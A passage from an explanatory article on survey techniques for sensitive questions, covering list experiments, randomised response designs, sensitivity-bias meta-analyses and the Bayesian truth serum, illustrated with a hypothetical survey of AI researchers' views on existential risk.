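But the team had also run *placebo* experiments, which replace the sensitive item with one that people should have little reason to lie about. They asked Russians about Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader; Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982; and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist candidate. If people had no reason to hide their views of these men, the direct and list estimates should have matched.

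| Survey | Politician | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81%, 79% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40%, 44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46%, 48% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
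| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

In March 2021, estimated support for Castro was 22 points lower when he appeared on a list than when people were asked about him directly, and Putin's was 19 or 23 points lower. Frye and colleagues attribute most of this to *artificial deflation*, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. Suppose people are 20 points less likely to count any politician on a list than to support him when asked directly. The average count then falls by 0.6 on a list of three and by 0.8 on a list of four, so the estimate for the fourth politician is 20 points too low. Random answering does not explain the results, because it pulls estimates towards 50 percent, and Grudinin's fell from 30 percent to 18.

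Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested than that fear explains the gap between his direct and list estimates, though they do not rule out some dishonesty. If fear did explain the gap, Russians would have to have been about as afraid to be honest about Castro and Brezhnev, and more afraid to be honest about Castro than they were in 2015. They would also have to have felt free to speak about Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had just arrested, since his direct and list estimates were nearly the same. Frye and colleagues find that match suspicious, because if the list understated Navalny's support as it did that of the others, many of his supporters must have hidden their views when asked directly.

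The problem persisted when the team replaced the lists of politicians with harmless statements, such as one about being satisfied with one's income. In that survey, run in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the gap grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Frye and colleagues now recommend that every list experiment include a placebo, and say that without theirs they might have made strong and possibly very wrong claims about preference falsification. Other researchers add a statement that is true of nobody to the control list, so that both groups see the same number of items.

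A placebo relies on the assumption that the lists undercount both items by the same amount, and the size of the undercount clearly varied. For Castro, it was 9 points in 2015, 22 in 2021 and 14 in 2022. Comparisons over time may still be valid if the error stays about the same. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's approval rose by 15 points on the direct question and by at least as much on the lists, so his popularity probably increased after the invasion, even if neither method gives its true level.

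## How does randomised response protect the person who answers?

*Randomised response* uses chance to hide a person's answer, whereas a list experiment uses the other items on the list. The respondent tosses a coin, rolls dice or draws a card out of sight, and what she says depends partly on the result, so nobody else can be sure what her answer means. The researchers know the odds, so they can still estimate how common a view is in the whole group.

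The method comes from *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965). Warner gave each interviewer a spinner that pointed to A with a known probability and to B otherwise, with each letter standing for a group. The respondent spun it unobserved and said only whether it pointed to her own group. An equivalent version uses two opposite statements. Utrecht University's *Warner's original method* gives an example about attitudes towards capital punishment.

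Suppose the professional society tries this version on 1,000 members. Ruth shuffles ten cards. Seven carry the statement "I think the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is worth worrying about", and three carry "I do not think the risk is worth worrying about". She draws one, keeps it hidden, and answers "yes" if the statement is true of her and "no" if it is false. If she says "yes", she may be a worried person who drew one of the seven cards or an unworried person who drew one of the three.

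### From answers to an estimate

Let *p* be the probability of drawing the first statement and π the share of members who are worried. Worried members say "yes" with probability *p*, and unworried members with probability 1 − *p*. The overall share of "yes" answers, λ, is therefore

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Multiplying out the right side gives (2p − 1)π + (1 − p), so

π = [λ − (1 − p)] / (2p − 1)

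In the society's survey, *p* is 0.7. If 38 percent of members say "yes", the estimate is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 20 percent. A count of 1,000 members gives the same result. Of the 200 who are worried, 140 draw the first statement and say "yes". Of the 800 who are not worried, 240 draw the second statement and say "yes". The total is 380, or 38 percent.

The standard error of the "yes" share is √(0.38 × 0.62/1,000), or about 1.5 points. Dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.4 here, raises it to 3.8 points for the estimate of π. A direct question would have a standard error of only 1.3 points if everyone answered it honestly. Warner showed that the variance has two parts:

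π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/[n(2p − 1)²]

The first part comes from sampling and would be the same for a direct question. The second part comes from the cards and makes up 89 percent of the total in this example.

A designer can make the estimate more precise by raising *p*, but each answer then reveals more about the person who gave it. The table shows what happens when 20 percent of members are worried.

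| Probability of drawing the first statement | Chance that someone who says "yes" is worried | Standard error with 1,000 people | People needed to match 1,000 honest direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a direct question) | 100% | 1.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 1.7 points | 1,900 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 2.5 points | 3,800 |
| 0.7 | 37% | 3.8 points | 9,200 |
| 0.6 | 27% | 7.8 points | 38,500 |
| 0.5 | 20% | no estimate possible | – |

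When *p* is 0.5, the interviewer can learn nothing about Ruth from a "yes", or about the society from all the answers together. Warner described the burden of cooperating as passing from the respondent to the interviewer as *p* falls from 1 to 0.5.

The extra noise is worth accepting if enough people would lie to a direct question. Warner considered a case in which 40 percent of a population belongs to a minority and a tenth of them claim to belong to the majority. The direct estimate of the majority's share is 4 points too high. If randomised response made everyone honest, its average squared error with 1,000 respondents would be 15 percent smaller than the direct question's at *p* = 0.7, but more than three times as large at *p* = 0.6. Warner left open whether people would be honest.

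### Simpler ways to add noise

Warner's design makes people work out whether a negative statement is true or false of them, and it wastes a lot of information. The *forced-response* design uses only one question. Respondents might roll two dice and say "yes" regardless of the truth if the total is 2, 3 or 4, say "no" if it is 11 or 12, and answer honestly otherwise. The chance of a forced "yes" is one in six and the chance of a forced "no" is one in twelve, so researchers estimate the true share by subtracting 1/6 from the share of "yes" answers and dividing by 3/4. With 1,000 people and a true share of 20 percent, the standard error is 2.0 points.

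*How to Improve the Efficiency of Randomised Response Designs* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and van der Heijden, 2005) ranks forced response among the most efficient designs. Some of that efficiency comes from weaker protection. Under the dice rule, someone who says "yes" has a 58 percent chance of holding the view. Warner's cards would be almost as precise if *p* were high enough to make a "yes" equally revealing.

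Many people dislike having to say "yes" to something that is false. The *unrelated-question* design avoids this by giving some respondents a harmless question instead, such as whether their mother was born in the first half of the year. Everyone can then answer truthfully, and researchers subtract the "yes" answers they expect to the harmless question from the total. To do this, they need to know what share of people would answer "yes" to it, or estimate that share from a second sample.

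The *crosswise* design needs no dice or cards. Ruth considers two questions, such as "Is the risk worth worrying about?" and "Is your mother's birthday in January or February?", and reports only whether her answers are the same or different. Her mother's birthday replaces Warner's spinner, and the formula is the same, with *p* now the share of mothers born in those months. Neither reply is an obvious way to deny being worried, whereas a nervous respondent in a forced-response survey can always say "no".

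### A referendum with a known result

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, 44 percent of likely voters said they would vote against it, but 57.6 percent of voters did. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro tested several survey methods against the official count. They telephoned people listed in public records as having voted, in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. In those counties, 65.3 percent had voted "no".

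Only about 30 percent of respondents said they had voted against the amendment when asked directly, and nearly 20 percent said they did not know or refused to answer. In the randomised response version, interviewers asked people to toss a coin and say "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Half of the amendment's opponents should have tossed tails and said "no", so doubling the share of "no" answers estimates the opposition. About 32 percent of those who answered said "no", which puts the opposition at 63 percent.

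| Method | Average error across the 19 counties, after weighting |
|---|---|
| Direct question | −23.6 points |
| List experiment | −14.9 points |
| Randomised response | +4.0 points |

Of these three methods, randomised response came closest to the truth, but privacy may not be the reason. The coin rule protected only people who said "yes", because anyone who said "no" revealed that they had not voted for the amendment, and not voting for it was the embarrassing position. The rule also never forced anyone to claim that position, since heads led to the socially approved answer.

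Some respondents also broke the rules. In a practice round, about 8 percent answered "no", although the correct answer was "yes" for everybody because everybody on the list had voted. When asked how their first toss had landed, 65 percent of those who replied said "heads", though only about half should have. Under one assumption about people who had not really tossed a coin, Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated opposition at 54.9 percent, which was still much nearer the true figure than the estimate from direct questioning. They think the practice round helped, and suggest that the lack of one may partly explain why Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) got poor results on voter turnout and doubted that people follow the procedure properly.

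### Who cheated at dice?

The Mississippi researchers knew how each county had voted but not how any one person had. In *More is not always better* (2018), Höglinger and Jann studied cheating in dice games, which they could check more closely. They recruited 6,505 people online and gave each a chance to win two dollars. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die on the screen and then reported whether they had been right. Only about a sixth would have won honestly, so the surplus of winners showed that about 25 percent had cheated. In a second game, players won by reporting a six. The software recorded each roll, so the researchers knew who had lied. Only about 5 percent had.

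Players were then asked, either directly or through one of the three simpler designs, whether they had reported honestly. In the prediction game, only 10 percent of the cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated question raised admissions to 15 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The crosswise design raised them to almost 30 percent, but it also classified about 11 percent of the honest players as cheaters.

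In the game with recorded rolls, about 70 percent of cheaters confessed when asked directly, and none of the indirect methods did better. Höglinger and Jann suspect that some cheaters confessed only because the researchers could have caught them in a lie, and that randomised response removed that risk. This fits Lelkes and colleagues' warning that complete anonymity can make answers less accurate.

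Forced response even gave a slightly negative cheating rate in this game, which can happen when innocent people refuse to say a forced "yes". Under the two-dice rule, for instance, if nobody had cheated and everyone said "no", the estimate would be −22 percent. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (2018), by Vosgerau and co-authors, reports nine experiments on this problem. Respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission, and in several of the experiments randomised response gave lower estimates than a direct question. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or was presented that way. That may help explain why the method succeeded in Mississippi, where the forced answer was the socially approved one.

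### Why a higher estimate may not be a truer one

Researchers rarely know the truth about the people they survey, so most tests of these methods compare an indirect estimate with a direct one. If the indirect method finds more of a disapproved behaviour, they conclude that it made people more honest. Survey researchers call this the "more is better" assumption. It holds only if people sometimes falsely deny the behaviour but never falsely admit to it.

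The dice games show how the assumption fails. In the prediction game, the crosswise estimate of cheating was about 15 percent, closer to the true 25 percent than any other method's estimate. But only about 7 points of it came from cheaters who admitted cheating, and the other 8 came from honest players. In the second game, the same kind of error made the crosswise estimate about 8 points too high, while direct questioning was accurate.

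Careless answers can produce this pattern, as they can in a list experiment. Random answers split evenly between "same" and "different", and the crosswise formula turns an even split into an estimate of 50 percent. If one respondent in ten answers at random, a behaviour that nobody engages in therefore appears to have a prevalence of 5 percent.

In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) checked for such errors by asking questions to which almost everybody should answer "no". In a German survey of 1,685 people, the crosswise estimates were 8 percent for having received a donated organ and 5 percent for having had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the direct one,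 which would have counted as a success by the usual standard.

An estimate that matches a known total can also be misleading. Höglinger and Diekmann asked about school qualifications and could compare each person's answer with an earlier one. The crosswise design had a false positive rate of 7 percent, but the overall estimate was about right because false negatives almost exactly cancelled out the false positives.

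These findings weaken the conclusion of Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (2005), that randomised response gives more valid data than other methods. Only six of their 38 studies checked individuals' answers against the truth, while the other 32 compared methods with each other. Walzenbach and Hinz, in *Pouring water into wine*, similarly criticise tests of the crosswise design, most of which studied disapproved behaviour and assumed that higher reported rates were more accurate ("more is better"). Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, in *The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025), looked only at studies that had checked individuals' answers and concluded that randomised response performs poorly in many settings.

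The assumption is doubtful for opinions about AI risk, because some researchers may hide that they are worried and others may hide that they are not.

### Asking a small group of experts

The frontier AI company with 200 researchers would have trouble using any of these designs. If all 200 answered a direct question, there would be no sampling error. With Warner's cards and *p* = 0.7, the random draw alone would produce a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The cards would therefore improve on the direct question only if dishonesty shifted the direct result by more than about 8 points and the cards made everyone honest. A check question of the kind Höglinger and Diekmann used would hardly help, because an 8 percent false positive rate would be no larger than that standard error.

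The researchers might not trust the cards either. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an experiment in which over 79 percent of respondents said they completely understood the randomised-response instructions, but fewer than 23 percent trusted the method to keep them fully anonymous. Experts in machine learning would probably understand the procedure, and some would calculate how much it revealed. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues recommend the two-dice rule partly because it seems to protect people more than it does. The rule has a 75 percent chance of calling for an honest answer, but the odds seem roughly even because only six of the eleven possible totals require one. A respondent who noticed this might reasonably wonder whether the organisers had disguised anything else.

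Repeating a question weakens the protection. If Ruth draws a new card for each of three versions of the same question and says "yes" each time, the chance that she is worried rises from 20 percent to 76 percent.

The organisers should therefore state the true odds and let people use their own coin or cards, since software could record the result. They should also avoid forced answers, because either "yes" or "no" could be embarrassing in a divided field. For 200 people, a plain anonymous questionnaire is probably better if an outside body runs it and asks for few personal details. Randomised response is more practical for a survey of the whole field. With 4,000 respondents and *p* = 0.8, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, and a check question could reveal a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

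## How large is the gap in surveys, and when does it appear?

Answers to direct questions usually differ from list experiment estimates by less than 10 percentage points, and on some topics by almost nothing. The gap is larger for support for authoritarian governments. It is also much larger when researchers compare what people say about their own fraud or cheating with records of what they did.

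### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017. They searched Google Scholar, archives of papers and data, and seven years of political science conference programmes, and found 487 experiments in 154 papers. For 285 of these, they could get both a direct estimate and a list estimate. They analysed the 264 in which researchers had expected people to overstate or understate something. Many researchers told them about unpublished list experiments that had "not found anything", so the search probably missed others like these.

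For each experiment, Blair and colleagues subtracted the list estimate from the direct one. If 20 percent of people admit to selling their votes and the list estimate is 28 percent, the gap is −8 points. They assumed that the true bias varies from study to study, and estimated both its average and its spread. The spread gives a prediction interval, the range where the true bias in a new study of the same topic would probably fall.

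*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* lists ten misstated numbers in the article's text and one sentence that was wrong as a result. For example, the text put the lower end of the prediction interval for racial prejudice at −16 points instead of −5. None of the corrections changes a conclusion, and the article's main table had the right figures. In percentage points, they are:

| Topic and expected error | Experiments | Average gap | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval |
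|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying, understated | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 | −25 to +8 |
| Voter turnout, overstated | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 | −12 to +26 |
| Racial prejudice, understated | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 | −5 to +12 |
| Religious prejudice, understated | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 | −12 to +9 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation, understated | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 | −22 to +20 |
| Tolerance about sexual orientation, overstated | 5 | −2 | −19 to +14 | −31 to +27 |
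| Opposition to authoritarian regimes, understated | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 | −31 to +16 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes, overstated | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 | −14 to +42 |
| All topics, understated | 196 | −4 | −5 to −2 | −26 to +19 |
| All topics, overstated | 68 | +12 | +8 to +15 | −13 to +36 |

Blair and colleagues were surprised to find little sign that people hide their prejudices. Other opinions that people might be expected to hide can also show no gap. In 2016, Coppock tested whether "shy" supporters of Donald Trump were misleading pollsters. According to the *Supplementary Materials* by Blair, Coppock and Moor, 32.5 percent of 5,290 respondents said directly that they would vote for Trump, and the list estimate was 29.6 percent. Allowing for sampling error, at most about 4 percent of respondents could have been hiding their support.

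The average gap for overstatement was 12 points, so the summary that biases are "typically smaller than 10 percentage points" fits understatement better. About a third of the overstatement experiments took place in authoritarian regimes, but some experiments elsewhere also produced large gaps. In one survey of 1,200 people, 72 percent said when asked directly that meaningful public service was very important to them, while the estimate from the list experiment was 33 percent.

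Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler (2019), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, pooled 303 estimates from 89 papers. Counting every gap in the expected direction as positive, they found an average of 8.5 points. Combining Blair and colleagues' two overall averages in the same way, weighted by the number of experiments, gives about 6 points. Junkermann and colleagues found larger gaps outside Western countries. Their 95 percent prediction interval ran from −11 to +28 points, so the average alone doesn't predict the result of a new survey well.

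### Four conditions for sensitivity bias

To explain why the gap varies so much, Blair and colleagues propose a *social reference theory*. It holds that a question produces sensitivity bias in someone's answer only if all four of these conditions are met:

1. The person has an audience in mind, which the theory calls a social referent.
2. She thinks this audience can learn her answer or make a good guess at it.
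3. She thinks the audience prefers a particular answer.
4. She expects a different answer to cost her or someone else something, such as embarrassment, money or safety.

The audience for a survey answer may be the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, an employer or the government. It may also be the respondent herself, if the truth would damage her self-image, and anonymity can't hide her answer from herself.

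A survey after Kenya's 2007 election shows how the bias can depend on the question. When asked directly, 23 percent of respondents said they had received money from a party or politician, close to the list estimate of 20 percent. Only 8 percent said directly that the money had influenced their vote, but the list estimate was 24 percent. Both questions had the same audiences, so under the theory, the difference would come from the third and fourth conditions. Respondents may have been more ashamed to admit that the money influenced their vote than that they took it. The two list estimates can't both be exactly right, because the money can't have influenced more people than received it, but each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points.

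Under an authoritarian government, all four conditions may well hold. People know which answer the government wants, may suspect that it can see their answers, and may fear prison. But suspicions vary. The Afrobarometer, a face-to-face survey in African countries, ends by asking people who they think sent the interviewer, and their answers include the government, God, a political party and a private company.

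The results by topic fit the theory, but they don't test it cleanly, because researchers asked about different topics in different settings. Interviewers conducted all 19 vote-buying experiments in person, and 27 of the 34 on authoritarian regimes. Of the 42 experiments on prejudice, 30 were online and only one was in person. People may have answered honestly about prejudice because no interviewer was present, in which case asking the same questions in person could produce a larger gap.

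Bursztyn and colleagues report a Norwegian experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone or web survey about the 2019 local elections. On the telephone, 4.2 percent falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 percent on the web, so having an interviewer on the line evidently made a small difference.

The theory allows for so many possible audiences that researchers could explain almost any gap afterwards by choosing one that fits. The theory is more useful if they say beforehand which audience matters and which answer it prefers. Blair and colleagues suggest asking respondents about this directly, to measure their second-order beliefs.

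### Answers checked against records

Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed studies that checked each person's answer against a record or measurement, and some of the gaps in those studies look far larger than any of the average gaps from list experiments.

| What people were asked about | True figure | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social security fraud, among people known to have committed it | 100% | 25% face to face, 19% by computer |
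| Tax evasion by firms in Uganda | 43% | 9% |
| Cheating when grading one's own test | 61% | 27% |
| A past conviction, among convicted people | 100% | 58% |
| Smoking during pregnancy, Norway | 15% | 13% |
| Not voting in the 2017 British election | 13% | 10% |
| Completing tertiary education, Norway | 37% | 43% |
| Covid vaccination, Québec | 67% | 69% |

Bursztyn and colleagues emphasise that self-reports of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating fall more than 50 percent short of the true figures. That is a relative shortfall, while Blair and colleagues measure bias in percentage points. If half of the people who did something deny it, the direct estimate is 50 percent too low however common the behaviour is. The bias is 50 percentage points if everyone did it, but only 5 if one person in ten did. A bias of less than 10 points can therefore mean that most of the people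 with something to hide are lying.

Some of these gaps are very large even in percentage points. In Uganda, the estimate of tax evasion from direct questions was 34 points too low. Firms that had evaded tax denied it 85 percent of the time, while only 5 percent of honest firms falsely admitted it. This difference suggests that the errors did not come mainly from confusion, which should have made both kinds of mistake common.

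People who admit to fraud may be prosecuted or have to repay money, while people who state an unpopular opinion in a democracy seldom face such consequences. In the social security study, people answering on a computer admitted fraud no more often than those facing an interviewer. The samples were small, but the result makes sense if people feared the benefits office rather than the interviewer. Where people risk only mild embarrassment, as with voting, reports of behaviour can be nearly accurate. Memory also affects what people report. Canadian adults reported 49 minutes of physical activity when devices measured 23, and some may have sincerely misjudged it.

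Nobody can check an opinion against a record in this way. The fraud studies show how badly direct questions can fail when people have a lot to lose, but they don't give researchers a number to apply to beliefs about AI risk, or even about immigration.

### What small averages can hide

The Ugandan study also tested a list experiment, which estimated that 20 percent of firms had evaded tax. That was 11 points higher than the estimate from the direct question, so a researcher without the records would have seen about a third of the true bias. The error rates that Bursztyn and colleagues give imply that only about 4 of those 11 points came from tax evaders who counted the evasion item truthfully, while about 6 came from honest firms that counted it by mistake.

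List experiments can also exaggerate a bias. After New Zealand's 2017 election, records showed that 6 percent of a sample had not voted. When asked directly, 4 percent said they had not voted, while the list experiment put the figure at 10 percent. Judged by the list estimate, the bias in the direct answers was 6 points, three times the actual 2 points.

Even lists that work as intended are too noisy to detect modest biases unless the sample is large. Only 59 of the 264 experiments in Blair and colleagues' analysis were large enough both to improve on the direct estimate and to demonstrate sensitivity bias reliably. In 98, the direct question would probably have come closer to the truth than the list. Pooling many experiments reduces the noise, but the averages for single topics are still uncertain by 5 points or more in each direction. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their finding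 of little bias may amount to "accepting the null", or treating a failure to detect bias as proof that there is none. They conclude more cautiously that average biases as large as 10 or 15 points can be ruled out in most cases.

Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. In a 1994 survey, respondents who were asked directly expressed less anger about affirmative action and race-based scholarships than the lists indicated, by 12 and 10 points. But they expressed more anger about a black family moving in next door and about interracial dating, by 12 points each. The four gaps average less than one point. Each gap has a standard error of more than 10 points, so they may all be noise. But four real biases could have produced the same average.

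Lists may also make people undercount, as Frye and colleagues' experiments with Fidel Castro suggest. An undercount lowers the list estimate on any topic, so it hides understatement and looks like overstatement. Suppose that people misreport by 8 points in whichever direction is expected of them, and that lists undercount everything by 4 points. The average gaps would then be −4 and +12, which match the overall figures in Blair and colleagues' table. This is only one possible explanation, but it would mean that people understate sensitive things about twice as much as the average suggests. It would also mean that they overstate support for authoritarian regimes less than it appears. Four of the 21 experiments on that subject are from Frye and colleagues' 2015 work. The gaps for Vladimir Putin in those four were 6 to 9 points, while the gap for Castro at the time was 9.

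Careless answers make the gap look larger when the belief or behavior is rare. If one respondent in ten picked a number at random, those answers could account for more than half of the average gap for vote buying, which few people admit to in most of the surveys.

### Populace and private opinion in America

The think tank Populace reports much larger gaps for ordinary political opinions. Its *Social Pressure Index* (2024) compares direct questions with list experiments on 64 statements. The polling company YouGov surveyed 19,879 people for the index, according to Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024).

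| Statement | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| We live in a mostly fair society | 37% | 7% |
| I trust the government to tell me the truth | 22% | 4% |
| I trust the media to tell me the truth | 24% | 7% |
| I have confidence in the Supreme Court | 36% | 21% |
| The country is headed in the wrong direction | 65% | 69% |
| Society is better off when individuals, not experts, make decisions | 67% | 75% |

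Populace concludes that Americans overstate their trust in institutions. In an interview with Weigel, *Todd Rose knows your private opinions*, Todd Rose of Populace described its methods as "really good at discovering when people aren't telling the truth". That is too confident, because an undercount as large as the 22 points that Frye and colleagues found for Castro could explain three of the four large gaps in the table. An undercount cannot explain the results for the last two statements, where the list estimates are higher than the direct ones. Those two results fit Populace's view that people are more disillusioned than they admit. Placebo items would help show how much of each gap comes from the lists themselves.

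Some of Populace's results also change suspiciously fast. Its *Private Opinion in America 2025* (2025) reports that the share of Asian Americans who privately think most people can be trusted fell from 64 to 33 percent in a year, while their direct answers hardly changed. With 300 Asian American respondents each year, the standard error of that change would be about 15 points. Among dozens of groups and statements, a few swings that large would then be likely even if nobody had changed their mind.

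For the statement that diversity programmes should be dismantled, the gap changed direction. In 2024, 32 percent agreed when asked directly and 40 percent in the list experiment, but in 2025 the figures were 35 and 29 percent. The change of government in January 2025 may have altered which answer people thought was safe, which would be consistent with social reference theory, or the reversal may be noise.

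Populace calls the direct answers "public" opinion, but people gave them to a polling company, not to their colleagues or under their own names. Someone can be honest with a pollster and still keep quiet at work. In answer to a direct question in the 2024 survey, 61 percent said that in the past year they had avoided saying things they believed because others might find them offensive. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite several experiments that made people's choices visible to others and found large differences between public and private behaviour. If a direct question and a list experiment give the same result, the direct question may already have been private enough for people to answer honestly.

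## Can people be rewarded for honest answers that nobody can check?

List experiments and randomised response try to make honest answers safe. A survey could also try to reward honest answers, but this is hard to do for opinions because there is no record of what Ruth privately thinks about AI risk. To get around this, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004, a scoring rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted.

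### Surprisingly common answers

Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. The score for choosing an answer is

log(actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares)

The *geometric mean* of two numbers is the square root of their product; for three numbers, it is the cube root, and so on. Suppose the professional society asks its members whether the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is worth worrying about, and 30 percent say yes. If everyone had predicted that 15 percent would say yes, each member who did scores log(0.30/0.15), or 0.69 using natural logarithms. Each member who said no scores log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. They lose points, despite being in the majority, because fewer members said no than everyone predicted.

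Respondents also receive a score for their predictions. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, give it as the sum, over all the answers, of

actual share × log(own predicted share / actual share)

multiplied by a constant that sets how much predictions count. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less. If the constant is 1, a member who predicted 15 percent loses 0.07 points, while one who predicted 25 percent would have lost less than 0.01.

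The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Ruth knows of at least one worried member, herself, so she should expect worry to be a little more common than an unworried colleague does. She should therefore expect the society as a whole to underestimate how common it is.

Suppose all members start out thinking it equally likely that 40 percent or 10 percent of the society is worried. Ruth is worried, so by Bayes' rule she raises the chance of the higher figure to 80 percent and predicts that 34 percent will say yes. Her unworried colleague lowers it to 40 percent and predicts 22 percent. If everyone else reasons like this and answers honestly, the two answers have these scores, leaving out the points for predictions:

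| Answer | Score if 40% are worried | Score if 10% are worried | Average score Ruth expects | Average score her colleague expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth worrying about | +0.42 | −0.83 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Not worth worrying about | −0.20 | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Both of them do better by telling the truth. Prelec proved more generally that honesty is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed and revise them by Bayes' rule. People with different opinions must also end up with different expectations about the group. The sample must be large enough that one answer hardly affects the totals, and respondents must care more about their scores than about anything they could gain by lying.

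Some of these assumptions are doubtful in the groups where people hide their views. If Ruth suspects that her colleagues are lying, the proof no longer shows that she would score best by answering honestly. Honesty is not the only equilibrium either, since everyone would get the same scores if they all reversed their answers and their predictions.

Pluralistic ignorance can cause honest answers to score lower than dishonest ones under the rule. Suppose that 30 percent of members are worried but members predict 45 percent, perhaps because the worried ones talk more. Saying yes then scores −0.41 and saying no scores 0.24. A worried member who knew from an earlier survey that her colleagues overestimated worry would score higher by denying her own. If they underestimated it, an unworried member who knew this could score higher by claiming to be worried.

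### Two thousand psychologists

The best-known use of the truth serum is a survey that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012. They wanted to know how many psychologists had engaged in *questionable research practices*, which fall short of fraud but make false findings more likely. An example is running several studies and reporting only those that worked. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and asked about nine such practices and about falsifying data. Of the psychologists contacted, 2,155 (36 percent) responded, and a third of them did not finish.

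The survey was anonymous, so the team could not pay people according to their scores. Instead, they told one group that they would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice, with the amount depending on how truthful the answers were. They did not explain the scoring, but said it used an algorithm published in *Science* and linked to the article. They told a control group only that they would make a donation for each respondent.

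The table gives the percentage who admitted each practice. The last column comes from a later Italian survey, which offered no reward for honesty.

| Practice | US, control group | US, truth serum | US, combined estimate | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4 | 66.5 | 78 | 47.9 |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 55.9 | 58.0 | 72 | 53.2 |
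| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7 | 27.4 | 42 | 16.4 |
| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6 | 22.5 | 36 | 10.4 |
| Rounding down a *p* value | 22.0 | 23.3 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8 | 50.0 | 67 | 40.1 |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect | 38.2 | 43.4 | 62 | 39.7 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0 | 35.0 | 54 | 37.4 |
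| Claiming without good grounds that demographics made no difference | 3.0 | 4.5 | 13 | 3.1 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6 | 1.7 | 9 | 2.3 |

Without the falsification item, the average admission rate was 33.0 percent in the control group and 36.6 percent with the truth serum. Only two of the ten differences, those for stopping early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted, were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

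John and her co-authors expected the truth serum to increase admissions most for the practices that were hardest to defend, because people would be most likely to lie about those. The results fit this, but mainly because of falsification, which only three people in the control group admitted. The odds of admitting it were 2.75 times as high with the truth serum. Without that item, the correlation between the size of the effect and how defensible people found the practice weakened from 0.94 to 0.59 and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

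The survey also could not show that the scoring rule caused the increase. People in the truth serum group were both asked to tell the truth and rewarded for it, and the request alone may have had an effect. No one checked the admissions against what the psychologists had done, so the team relied on the "more is better" assumption. That assumption is more plausible here than for many sensitive topics, since psychologists have little apparent reason to falsely confess to making up data.

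### Guesses about colleagues

The combined estimates in the table are much higher than the admission rates because they rely partly on what respondents believed about other psychologists. John and her co-authors estimated the share of psychologists who had ever used each practice in three ways, and the combined estimate is the geometric mean of the three. The first estimate is the admission rate. The second is the respondents' average guess at how many psychologists had used the practice. The third is the admission rate divided by the share of users who respondents thought would admit it in a survey. If 35 percent admit to a practice and respondents think half of those who have used it would say so, the third estimate is 70 percent.

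1.7 percent admitted falsifying data, but the combined estimate was 9 percent, so the other two figures must have averaged about 20 percent. The finding that nearly one in ten psychologists had falsified data therefore came mostly from respondents' suspicions about one another. Those suspicions may have been right, since people who falsify data probably lie about it, but a psychologist has little way of knowing how often strangers falsify data.

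Fiedler and Schwarz's *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2015) suggests that such guesses are crude. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate the percentage of all hypothesis tests in which scientists used each practice. That percentage should be far lower than the percentage of scientists who have ever used the practice, because few would use it every time. But the students' estimates nearly matched the percentages of American psychologists who had admitted to using each practice at least once. Fiedler and Schwarz suspect that people answer both questions from a general sense of how familiar or plausible a practice seems.

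### "Ever" and "often"

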